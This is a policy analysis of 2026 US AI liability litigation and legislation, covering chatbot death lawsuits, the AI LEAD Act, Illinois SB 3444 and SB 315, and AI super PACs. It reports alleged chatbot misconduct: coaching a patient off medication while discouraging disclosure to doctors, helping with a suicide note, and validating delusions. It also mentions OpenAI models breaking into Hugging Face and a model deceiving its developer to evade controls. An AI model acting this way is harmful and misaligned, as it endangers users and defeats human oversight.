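Most of these suits rely on negligence, product liability or both. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm as a result. Product liability concerns defects in the product itself, such as a flawed design or an inadequate warning. Where the law imposes strict liability, the manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was careful.

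Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, worried that her anti-seizure drug was affecting her speech in job interviews. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, her parents allege that in January 2026 ChatGPT gave her a schedule for cutting her dose from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days, and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died around 12 February, two days after her last dose. Her parents sued in October, and no court has ruled on their claims. OpenAI says it has withdrawn the model involved, GPT-4o, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

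To prove negligence, the parents must show that a careful developer would have stopped the model from writing such a schedule. Their best evidence may be OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but that the guidance on medical advice has less authority. The parents argue in their complaint that OpenAI therefore "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". The difference between the two rules also supports their product claim, because it suggests that a safer design was available. OpenAI could respond that a firm ban on advice about medicines would block many useful answers.

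Causation is harder to prove because the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who take their medicine. The parents must show that stopping the drug probably caused Wan's death. It helps them that a test found the drug at about a fifth of the usual minimum level in her body. But a California jury can reduce damages if it finds that Wan's own choices made her partly at fault. The New York Times found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. OpenAI could argue that this shows she knew the risk, while her parents could argue that the model had many chances to warn her.

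### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Product liability traditionally covers goods, not services or ideas, so a court must first decide whether a chatbot is a product. The best-known ruling came in a case brought by Megan Garcia. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after a long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to fictional characters. She sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, and Google in federal court in Florida. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* lists her claims, which included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

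The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but she allowed the company behind the app to assert its users' right to receive that output, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site. She also let Garcia pursue Google over its alleged role in developing the app.

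*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech organization FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory and says courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticizes the ruling. The critics have a point, since courts do not normally hold a novelist liable for a reader's suicide. But a chatbot, unlike a novelist, adjusts each sentence to a particular child's replies, which is a fair reason to treat its design differently.

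Section 230 is a weaker defence for chatbots than for social media, because a chatbot composes its own answers instead of hosting what users post. A company could still argue that the model only rearranges what other people wrote. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 bill would have ruled out the Section 230 defence.

NPR reports that Character.AI settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026. As a result, no appeals court will review Conway's ruling, which does not bind other judges. A court cannot refuse to schedule a question as a committee chair can, but a defendant can pay the plaintiffs to drop the case, which in Schattschneider's terms makes a public conflict private again.

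A company that faces many similar suits has a particular reason to settle the strongest ones, as the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974. Suppose a family would receive $20 million if it won at trial, and 50 other families are suing the same company. Each of the other suits will cost the company $1 million more if it loses this trial and $1 million less if it wins. If the family has an 80 percent chance of winning, a trial will cost the company 0.8 × (20 + 50) − 0.2 × 50, or $46 million on average, while the family will receive an average of $16 million. Both do better by settling for an amount in between. If the family's chance is 20 percent, the company gains $26 million on average from a trial and will refuse to settle. Courts may therefore rule mostly on the weaker cases. Nobody outside Character.AI knows whether it reasoned this way.

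### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, which NPR says offered to help write his suicide note. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death and unfair competition, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. They also claim, under both negligence and strict liability, that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI did not warn users of the danger.

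At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the Raines' suit with about a dozen others so that one judge could handle the evidence and legal questions they had in common. One of the claimants' lawyers objected, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The cases then had to wait for the court to assign a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the claimants, says in *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* that the shared questions include whether GPT-4o is a defective product. The Raines' suit was still pending in September.

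Some of the cases involve harm to people who never used the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and Soelberg's sued in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge let both suits continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge reasoned that ChatGPT's design might have caused one death but not the other.

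OpenAI is also defending suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). If the court accepts the second argument, two federal judges in Florida will have ruled differently within two years on whether chatbots are products.

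| Case | Alleged harm | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Pending with the coordinated California cases |
| Suits by the Adams and Soelberg estates | A murder and a suicide | Both allowed to continue |
| *Gavalas v. Google* | Suicide of a 36-year-old | Filed in March 2026 |
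| Florida State University suits | Mass shooting | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
| The Wan family's suit | Death after stopping a drug | Filed in October 2026 |
| Suits by nine states against OpenAI | Mainly misleading claims about safety | Filed in June and October 2026 |

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states did so on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were not. To prove deceptive marketing, a state does not usually have to show that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. The complaints also go beyond harm to children. They cite the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Iowa's includes a separate count about the testing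 of autonomous agents.

### The AI LEAD Act

On 16 September 2025 three parents, including Megan Garcia and Adam Raine's father, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about chatbots that had harmed their children. In her written testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to design choices such as a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Senator Durbin previewed a liability bill at the hearing, and he and Senator Hawley introduced it on 29 September as the AI LEAD Act.

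The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue a developer on four grounds:

- a careless design
- inadequate instructions or warnings
- a broken promise about the product
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken all possible care

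The last of these, strict liability, would require claimants to prove that the product was defective, but not that a reasonable alternative could have reduced the risk. Claimants who alleged a careless design would have to prove that there was such an alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Wan's parents might point to the copyright rule as a reasonable alternative. California law can already be more generous to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a design caused an injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The bill would leave stronger state protections like this in place.

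A Californian would therefore benefit mainly from the bill's other provisions, which would settle that an AI system can be a product, void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, and require courts to presume that a danger was not obvious to a user under 18. Companies could still invoke the First Amendment, because Congress cannot remove a constitutional defence by statute.

A company that uses another firm's model would usually be liable only if it had substantially modified or deliberately misused the model, or if the developer could not be made to pay. Developers would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification, which open-model firms would probably welcome. The bill would also apply to suits filed after it passed, even if the harm occurred earlier. National Law Review says this raises concerns about fairness and due process.

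The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists the bill's supporters, including parents' groups, Encode, Issue One, the AI company Bria and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. Trial lawyers would gain work from the bill, although that does not make their arguments wrong. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. Large developers have had little reason to fight the bill publicly while it sits in committee.

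BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day Durbin introduced it. On that record, it has had no hearing of its own and no committee or floor vote, and has stopped at the same stage as Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 bill. At least two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, signed on in March 2026, but the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and Durbin is retiring.

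Other members have taken up parts of the idea. Senator Blackburn's draft of March 2026 contains similar grounds for suing and would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). In September, Hawley announced a bill to make companies liable for designing AI agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly, though recklessness would be harder to prove than carelessness. Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). After the midterm elections, Democrats were preparing legislation on both company liability and testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

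### Did the lawsuits change the agenda?

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained how a small group can lose control of a policy issue. Such a group often dominates a policy for years, helped by a favourable public image of the subject and a sympathetic venue. Opponents who lose in that venue look for another, such as a court, a state or a different committee. Moving to a new venue can change the subject's image, which then leads other venues to take it up. The book's leading example was American nuclear power, which lost its protected position as critics took safety questions to other committees, regulators, states and the courts.

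The state suits against OpenAI are a clear case of such venue shifting. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) says that the eight attorneys general "did not wait" for federal rules. The families' suits are a less clear case, because a parent may sue for compensation or an explanation without planning to influence Congress. Their lawyers, however, work in both venues. The Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center have each sued AI companies and endorsed the AI LEAD Act.

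Blumenthal and Hawley had raised liability in the Senate in 2023, before Garcia sued, so the lawsuits did not put it on the agenda. But they probably changed the kind of harm senators talked about. No witness at the Senate's AI oversight hearings in 2023 came to describe an injury, but in 2025 three parents testified, two of whom had brought the best-known lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act followed within two weeks, and its findings mention teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them. The effect of the suits is hard to separate from that of the deaths, which journalists might have reported anyway, but a suit puts detailed allegations and chat logs on a public record.

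State legislatures responded too, but companies often influenced the bills they considered. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after using Character.AI, asked Colorado legislators for a law to protect children. NPR reports that a sponsor promised to consult her, but the bill appeared without her input. An anonymous source told NPR that Google had worked on the bill with a nonprofit group, and a Republican legislator said a Google lobbyist had been "shopping" it for a sponsor.

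Colorado's final law exempts 12 categories of chatbot. Critics say these exemptions could cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The law also requires only "technically feasible" measures against some harms, and one of Montoya's lawyers fears that this gives companies a new defence. Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor, replied that legislators had to protect ordinary commercial uses. If NPR's sources are right, the families' campaign put the issue on the agenda, but Google used proposal power to influence the text.

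### Children and catastrophic risk

Attention to children could have increased attention to catastrophic risk or displaced it. Crenson's finding that collective issues tend to promote one another suggests an increase. On the day Hawley and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, Hawley also introduced a bill to test advanced AI, which offers some support for this view. The bill's testing programme would examine systems that might escape human control, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The AI LEAD Act covers all AI systems, so people could use it after a hospital accident as well as after harm from a chatbot.

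By the autumn of 2026, though, Hawley was contrasting company accountability with extreme risks. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as wanting to hold companies accountable "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world". He suspected that executives were using talk of extreme risks to seek an antitrust exemption and a role in writing their own rules.

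Child-safety bills have also moved further than Hawley's testing bill, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025. The House passed the KIDS Act by 266 votes to 117 in June 2026, and the same Senate committee approved its own version of the Kids Online Safety Act in August, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. But the campaign for children's online safety began with social media, years before the chatbot suits, and many Republicans who want to protect children oppose regulating AI development. The committee could have held back the testing bill because of that opposition, even if nobody had mentioned children.

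In its version of the child-safety legislation, the House removed the Senate's duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. Senator Rand Paul then blocked quick passage of the Senate version because he thought the duty would lead platforms to restrict lawful speech.

The chatbot suits do not seem to have caused the Senate's turn to catastrophic risk in September 2026. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) links the growing alarm to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone. Senators were discussing a duty of care for developers, government audits, and preemption of some state laws. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that the Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat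 released a framework on catastrophic risk on 7 October, the same day as Trahan's liability draft. Congress could evidently discuss both subjects at once. One may still have displaced the other in committee schedules or staff time, but the public record offers little evidence of it.

### Should courts go first?

Some lawyers think courts can handle most liability questions without a new statute. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee in September 2026 that the common law is "flexible and adaptable" enough for new situations (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). A judge can examine what a particular model did before deciding what its developer should have done, while a legislature has to guess at future products. If one state's courts make a mistake, courts in other states don't have to follow it. Waiting to legislate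 also avoids the risk that companies will write exemptions into an early law, as critics say happened in Colorado.

This is a good argument against defining every AI defect by statute, but a weaker one for doing nothing. Cases take years, and companies can settle those most likely to produce an unwelcome precedent. Courts can interpret Section 230 but cannot repeal it. And no verdict can fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer. Ohm himself urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers rather than leave everything to the courts.

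Congress could settle whether AI systems are products and whether Section 230 covers them, and let courts decide what counts as a reasonable design. The AI LEAD Act mostly takes this approach, though it does not change Section 230. Until a legislature acts, developers face claims of uncertain size under different states' laws, which gives them a reason to seek a liability shield like the one proposed in Illinois.

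## Illinois: a proposed liability shield and the safety law that passed

In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator from Chicago, introduced SB 3444, which would have protected AI developers from lawsuits over the worst disasters their models might cause. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. It never came to a vote. In May the Illinois legislature instead passed SB 315, a safety law that both companies supported. It requires the independent audits that California had dropped from SB 53, but gives injured people no new right to sue.

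### One disaster under the proposed shield

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, dealt with "critical harms". It defined these as cases in which a frontier model caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or something the model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

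A developer that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would escape liability if it had published a safety protocol, followed that protocol until the model's release, and, at release, published a report summarizing its test results.

Suppose a developer carelessly tests the filter meant to stop its model from helping people make biological weapons. Someone gets past the filter and uses the model's instructions to release a pathogen that kills 150 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims' families could win damages from the developer by proving that its carelessness helped cause the deaths. Under SB 3444, they would lose if the developer had met the two conditions and had not been reckless. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. The families could still sue the attacker, who probably could not pay.

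If the same attack killed 99 people and did little other damage, the shield would not apply. At a hypothetical $10 million per death, the careless developer would face claims of $990 million for 99 deaths and none for 150 deaths.

The two conditions were also easy to meet. The protocol had to include only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, and the bill set no standard for how good these had to be. The developer had to state "whether and how" outsiders would assess the risks, so it could apparently comply by writing that none would. It had to follow the protocol only until release, so it could ignore warnings after that and keep the shield, unless doing so was reckless. It did not need to publish anything for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

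A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a US federal agency test its models. A year earlier, OpenAI had asked California Governor Newsom for nearly the same two alternatives. The resemblance suggests that OpenAI influenced the Illinois text or that Cunningham borrowed from the company's public proposals, but it does not show who drafted the bill.

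### OpenAI and Anthropic disagree

OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). The company also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework. PPC Land (2026) called OpenAI's support for the bill a notable shift, because the company had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills until then. The shield would not have helped OpenAI with the chatbot lawsuits it already faced, which involve far fewer deaths than the shield would cover.

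There is a reasonable case for some limit on AI developers' liability. A developer might keep a useful model off the market for fear of a ruinous judgment, and liability deters poorly once the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Congress limited the liability of nuclear power companies for similar reasons in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, but that law requires the companies to carry insurance and contribute to a pool that compensates victims. SB 3444 had no insurance requirement and no fund, so victims would have borne most of the loss.

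Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", which overstates it, because developers would still have been liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. Two law professors made more precise criticisms to Munis. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, so requiring intent or recklessness set the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, objected that companies would get nearly total protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

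The shield would have protected Anthropic too, so opposing the bill went against its narrow financial interest. Its opposition was consistent with its position in 2024, when it asked California to hold developers responsible after a catastrophe. But experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. If Anthropic thought so too, it gave up little by opposing the bill, and doing so made it look more responsible than its main competitor.

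Anthropic backed another bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a public safety and child protection plan and report serious incidents. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, according to the bill's findings, so this part would have changed little for Anthropic. But according to Munis, the bill would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. OpenAI was already defending lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, so it had more to lose from that provision than Anthropic.

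In Illinois, the two companies fought over liability and then supported the same safety rules, which counts against the prediction that developers would disagree more about safety rules than about liability.

### No vote on the shield

The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the bill went to a Senate panel on AI and social media on 18 February. The Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. The record lists no vote. FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) also listed no votes on Anthropic's preferred bill as of mid-May.

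The shield bill's return to the Assignments Committee does not prove that senators rejected it. SB 3312, an earlier bill with the same title as SB 315, went back on the same day under the same rule, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). But legislators had already moved safety rules like those in SB 3312 into another bill, and the record shows no later action on the shield.

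OpenAI therefore needed a majority in both chambers for a measure that was hard to defend in public. Companies usually create this problem for their opponents, whose bills a single gatekeeper may be able to block.

Anthropic's dissent made this harder. It gave journalists a dispute between two well-known rivals to report, and legislators could no longer assume that the whole industry wanted the shield. In Schattschneider's terms, the conflict had widened. But SB 3444 had already gone more than two months without a vote when Anthropic's opposition became public in April, so the bill might well have failed anyway. An explanation from Cunningham or the panel's chair would be better evidence of why it failed than the timing is.

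### The safety law

On 13 May Cunningham and other Senate Democrats announced eight AI bills. They modelled the bills on laws in California and New York, hoping to create a "de facto national standard", as CBS News' *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* reported. Cunningham estimated that the three states made up about 40 percent of the American AI market. One of the bills was SB 315, sponsored in the Senate by Mary Edly-Allen.

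SB 315 began in 2025 as a bill about predatory loans. An amendment replaced its entire text with the new AI law (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, eight days after the announcement, and the House passed it 110 to 0 the next week, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The Consumer Technology Association (2026), a trade group with more than 1,200 member companies, complained to Edly-Allen that the legislature was advancing broad rules at the end of the session without enough deliberation. The complaint was fair, and the episode shows that control of the timetable can help supporters of regulation as well as its opponents.

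Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July with Anthropic's representatives present, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). He said many members of Congress were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a largely unsupervised model, or a model's escape from control. CBS News reports the property threshold correctly as $1 billion, while NPR Illinois gives it as $1 million.

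Most of the law's duties fall on developers above the same thresholds as in SB 53, $500 million in annual revenue and 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The other main provisions are these:

- **Audits:** Every year, an independent auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The developer may not pay according to the result, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
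- **Incident reports:** Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty also applies to frontier developers with less revenue.
- **Penalties:** The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- **Dates:** The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

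The reporting deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, but the definition of an incident is narrow. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, apparently without injuring anyone. Under the Illinois law, a developer would probably have to report a similar event only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The penalties are also small, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company that has to hire an auditor.

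| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company positions | OpenAI for, Anthropic against | Anthropic for | Both for |
| Published safety plan | A condition of the shield | Required | Required |
| Suits by injured people | Barred for many critical harms | New liability for harm to children | No new right to sue, but existing claims survive |
| Outcome | No vote | No recorded vote by mid-May | Became law |

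SB 315 omits the liability for harm to children that SB 3261 had proposed. The rest of the package covered subjects such as consumer protection and education, so the omission does not mean that legislators had dropped children's safety.

### Why the audits survived

TechNet, the trade association that had also opposed SB 1047 in California, focused on the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a Senate committee that Illinois would require private firms to reach "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards or certifications. This is a serious objection, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether a developer had followed a vaguely worded framework. But an audit under SB 315 mainly compares a developer's conduct with its own promises, so the auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe.

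*Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, argued that audits would be expensive for companies with few or no lawyers. The law's $500 million revenue threshold for audits largely addresses this concern, although Kudon thought the figure would seem small as the industry grew. His objection to the definitions is stronger, because the law counts the computing power used to train an original model as well as any later changes to it. A start-up that adapts a very large open model might therefore count as a frontier developer. It would not need an auditor, but it would have to publish a short report on the model and report incidents.

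Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing in the first version would stop his "next-door neighbor" from working as an auditor. In response, sponsors required auditors to be independent and have technical expertise. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said legislators had kept the audits after finding that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do them. He had included audits in an earlier House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

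OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers, supported a bill that included an audit requirement from the start, so TechNet could not present its objection as the industry's common view. Both companies can also afford auditors more easily than a company just above the threshold can. The delay until 2028 may also have made the requirement easier to accept, especially since Congress could override it before then, for example by passing the FRONTIER Act.

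### The clause on private suits

The first version of the new text before the Illinois General Assembly already allowed only the Attorney General to seek penalties. A second amendment added that nothing in the law establishes "a private right of action associated with violations of this Act".

Illinois courts sometimes infer a right to sue from a statute that does not mention one, if the statute aims to protect people like the claimant and would not work properly without that right. The added clause all but rules out that inference, so it is more than a repetition.

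It is not clear who asked for the clause. Schweikert attributes the amendments as a group to recommendations and requests from the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. He does not list OpenAI. Any of the four could have wanted the clause, or a legislative lawyer could have added it as a routine clarification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026), a record of the Executive Committee's vote, shows that all 13 members, including Curran and Cunningham, backed the amendment on 20 May.

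Ordinary tort claims survive because another section of the law, which was in both versions, states that the law's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The families of the 150 people in the earlier example could still sue the careless developer for negligence, and at $10 million per death their claims would total $1.5 billion. If the developer had also broken its own safety framework, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and the money would go to a state fund.

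The developer's framework might even help the families prove their case, like the plans published under SB 53, and in Illinois they would also have an audit report. Illinois courts generally treat a violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence. The developer might argue that the clause on private suits rules this out, but the families would be suing under negligence law and using the violation only as evidence.

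For people already injured, keeping existing claims therefore matters much more than lacking a new one. A private right of action would have mattered most before any disaster, for example if a developer skipped its audit and the Attorney General did nothing.

### Why only the state can enforce the law

The clause changed the bill only slightly, because the first text already reserved penalties for the Attorney General. Companies had reason to prefer enforcement by the Attorney General to private lawsuits, and Anthropic helped shape the amendments that included the clause. But there is no sign that a legislator or advocacy group proposed a private right of action for SB 315 and met resistance, so it is hard to argue that the law would have included one if companies had had less influence.

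The sponsors may have offered the clause to win Republican votes. Senate Republicans were among those whose requests led to the amendments, and Curran voted for the amendment that contained the clause. Democrats held 40 of the Senate's 59 seats, so the sponsors did not need Republican votes to pass the bill, but they may have wanted a large bipartisan majority, perhaps to show Congress that state regulation had broad support. At least 12 Senate Republicans voted for the bill, but most of the amendments they had asked for probably concerned the audits.

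Illinois legislators also had their own reasons to be wary of private enforcement. The state's 2008 law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, lets people sue companies directly. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that they could do so without proving actual harm, and Facebook later paid $650 million to settle one case. In 2024 the legislature limited how much claimants could recover. This history could plausibly have led legislators to prefer public enforcement, but companies had also lobbied for the 2024 limit, so that preference is not wholly separate from their influence.

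The simplest explanation for the lack of a private right of action is that the sponsors copied the California and New York laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that all three states' laws omit that right and leave enforcement to the attorney general. Schweikert reports that industry lobbyists had urged Illinois to help create a common standard, and Kudon complained that the audits broke a principle, set "at the very beginning", that the three states would follow the same framework. If the sponsors did copy, companies influenced which laws they copied, even if no company asked for the enforcement clause.

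The legislators could depart from the model they copied, and did so to require annual audits. But audits had organized supporters, a sponsor who had already proposed them, and two leading developers willing to accept them. A private right of action seems to have had none of these. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, thought the sponsors had built on approaches they believed were "politically achievable". That fits the idea of anticipated reactions, although he was describing the law generally and did not identify whose reaction the sponsors feared.

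The California law that Illinois copied had already left out liability, probably because its sponsor expected another veto. A decision made with one governor in mind can therefore affect laws in other states. Anthropic hopes that other states will build on the Illinois law. Any that do will start from a text that leaves enforcement to public officials, even if no company asks for that.

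## The 2026 US elections: super PACs and the threat to legislators

A legislator has a stronger reason not to introduce a bill if she expects an industry to spend millions of dollars against her than if she expects a veto, because she could lose her seat and not just the bill. In August 2025 AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs formed to elect candidates who favoured light regulation and to defeat some who did not. Super PACs can spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates.

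### When a threat to spend money works

Under Bachrach and Baratz's four conditions, the threat works only if a legislator knows what the donors want, sees their opposition as harmful, would rather give up the bill than face that opposition, and believes the donors would spend the money.

In a hypothetical example, a legislator values winning her next election at 100 and introducing the bill at 3. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a super PAC will attack her if she introduces it, and an attack would cut her chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Her expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100, or 2, which is less than 3, so she introduces the bill. If the chance of an attack is 50 percent, the expected loss rises to 10 and she drops the bill. But if an attack also brings her publicity and donations, so that it cuts her chance of winning by only 5 points, the expected loss at that same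 50 percent chance is 2.5 and she introduces the bill.

Bachrach and Baratz also distinguish power from force, which A uses when B refuses to comply and A carries out the threat. A super PAC that attacks the legislator who wrote an existing law is using force against that legislator, and gains power only if other legislators notice and hold back. They add that threats often fail because the person making them wrongly assumes that the target shares his values.

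The AI donors had a model in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that in 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the newspaper that members of both parties were "scared" the AI industry would do the same. His group campaigns for AI regulation, so he is not neutral, but if he was right, Fairshake's record made legislators fear Leading the Future before it had defeated anyone.

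### Money pledged, raised and spent

Leading the Future's main donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, who together gave $25 million. The network wants a single national framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. It has one arm for Democratic candidates, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

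The network has announced much larger totals than its filings show. It said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS. But Leading the Future reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that its main committee received $50.3 million that year and paid out $11 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the announced total had passed $140 million by April 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on FEC filings, shows that the network's super PACs had raised $80.8 million by late November. Some of the difference may be pledges that donors never paid, and some may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

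Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First supports transparency rules for frontier developers and export controls on advanced chips, and it opposes federal preemption of state laws. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic prohibited spending the money on elections. However, a gift for public education can free other donations for campaigning. Anthropic's Dario Amodei separately gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC.

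By June the nonprofit said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributed half of that to Anthropic, which would mean the company had given far more than the original $20 million. A person familiar with the matter had told Axios in June that the company had not done so.

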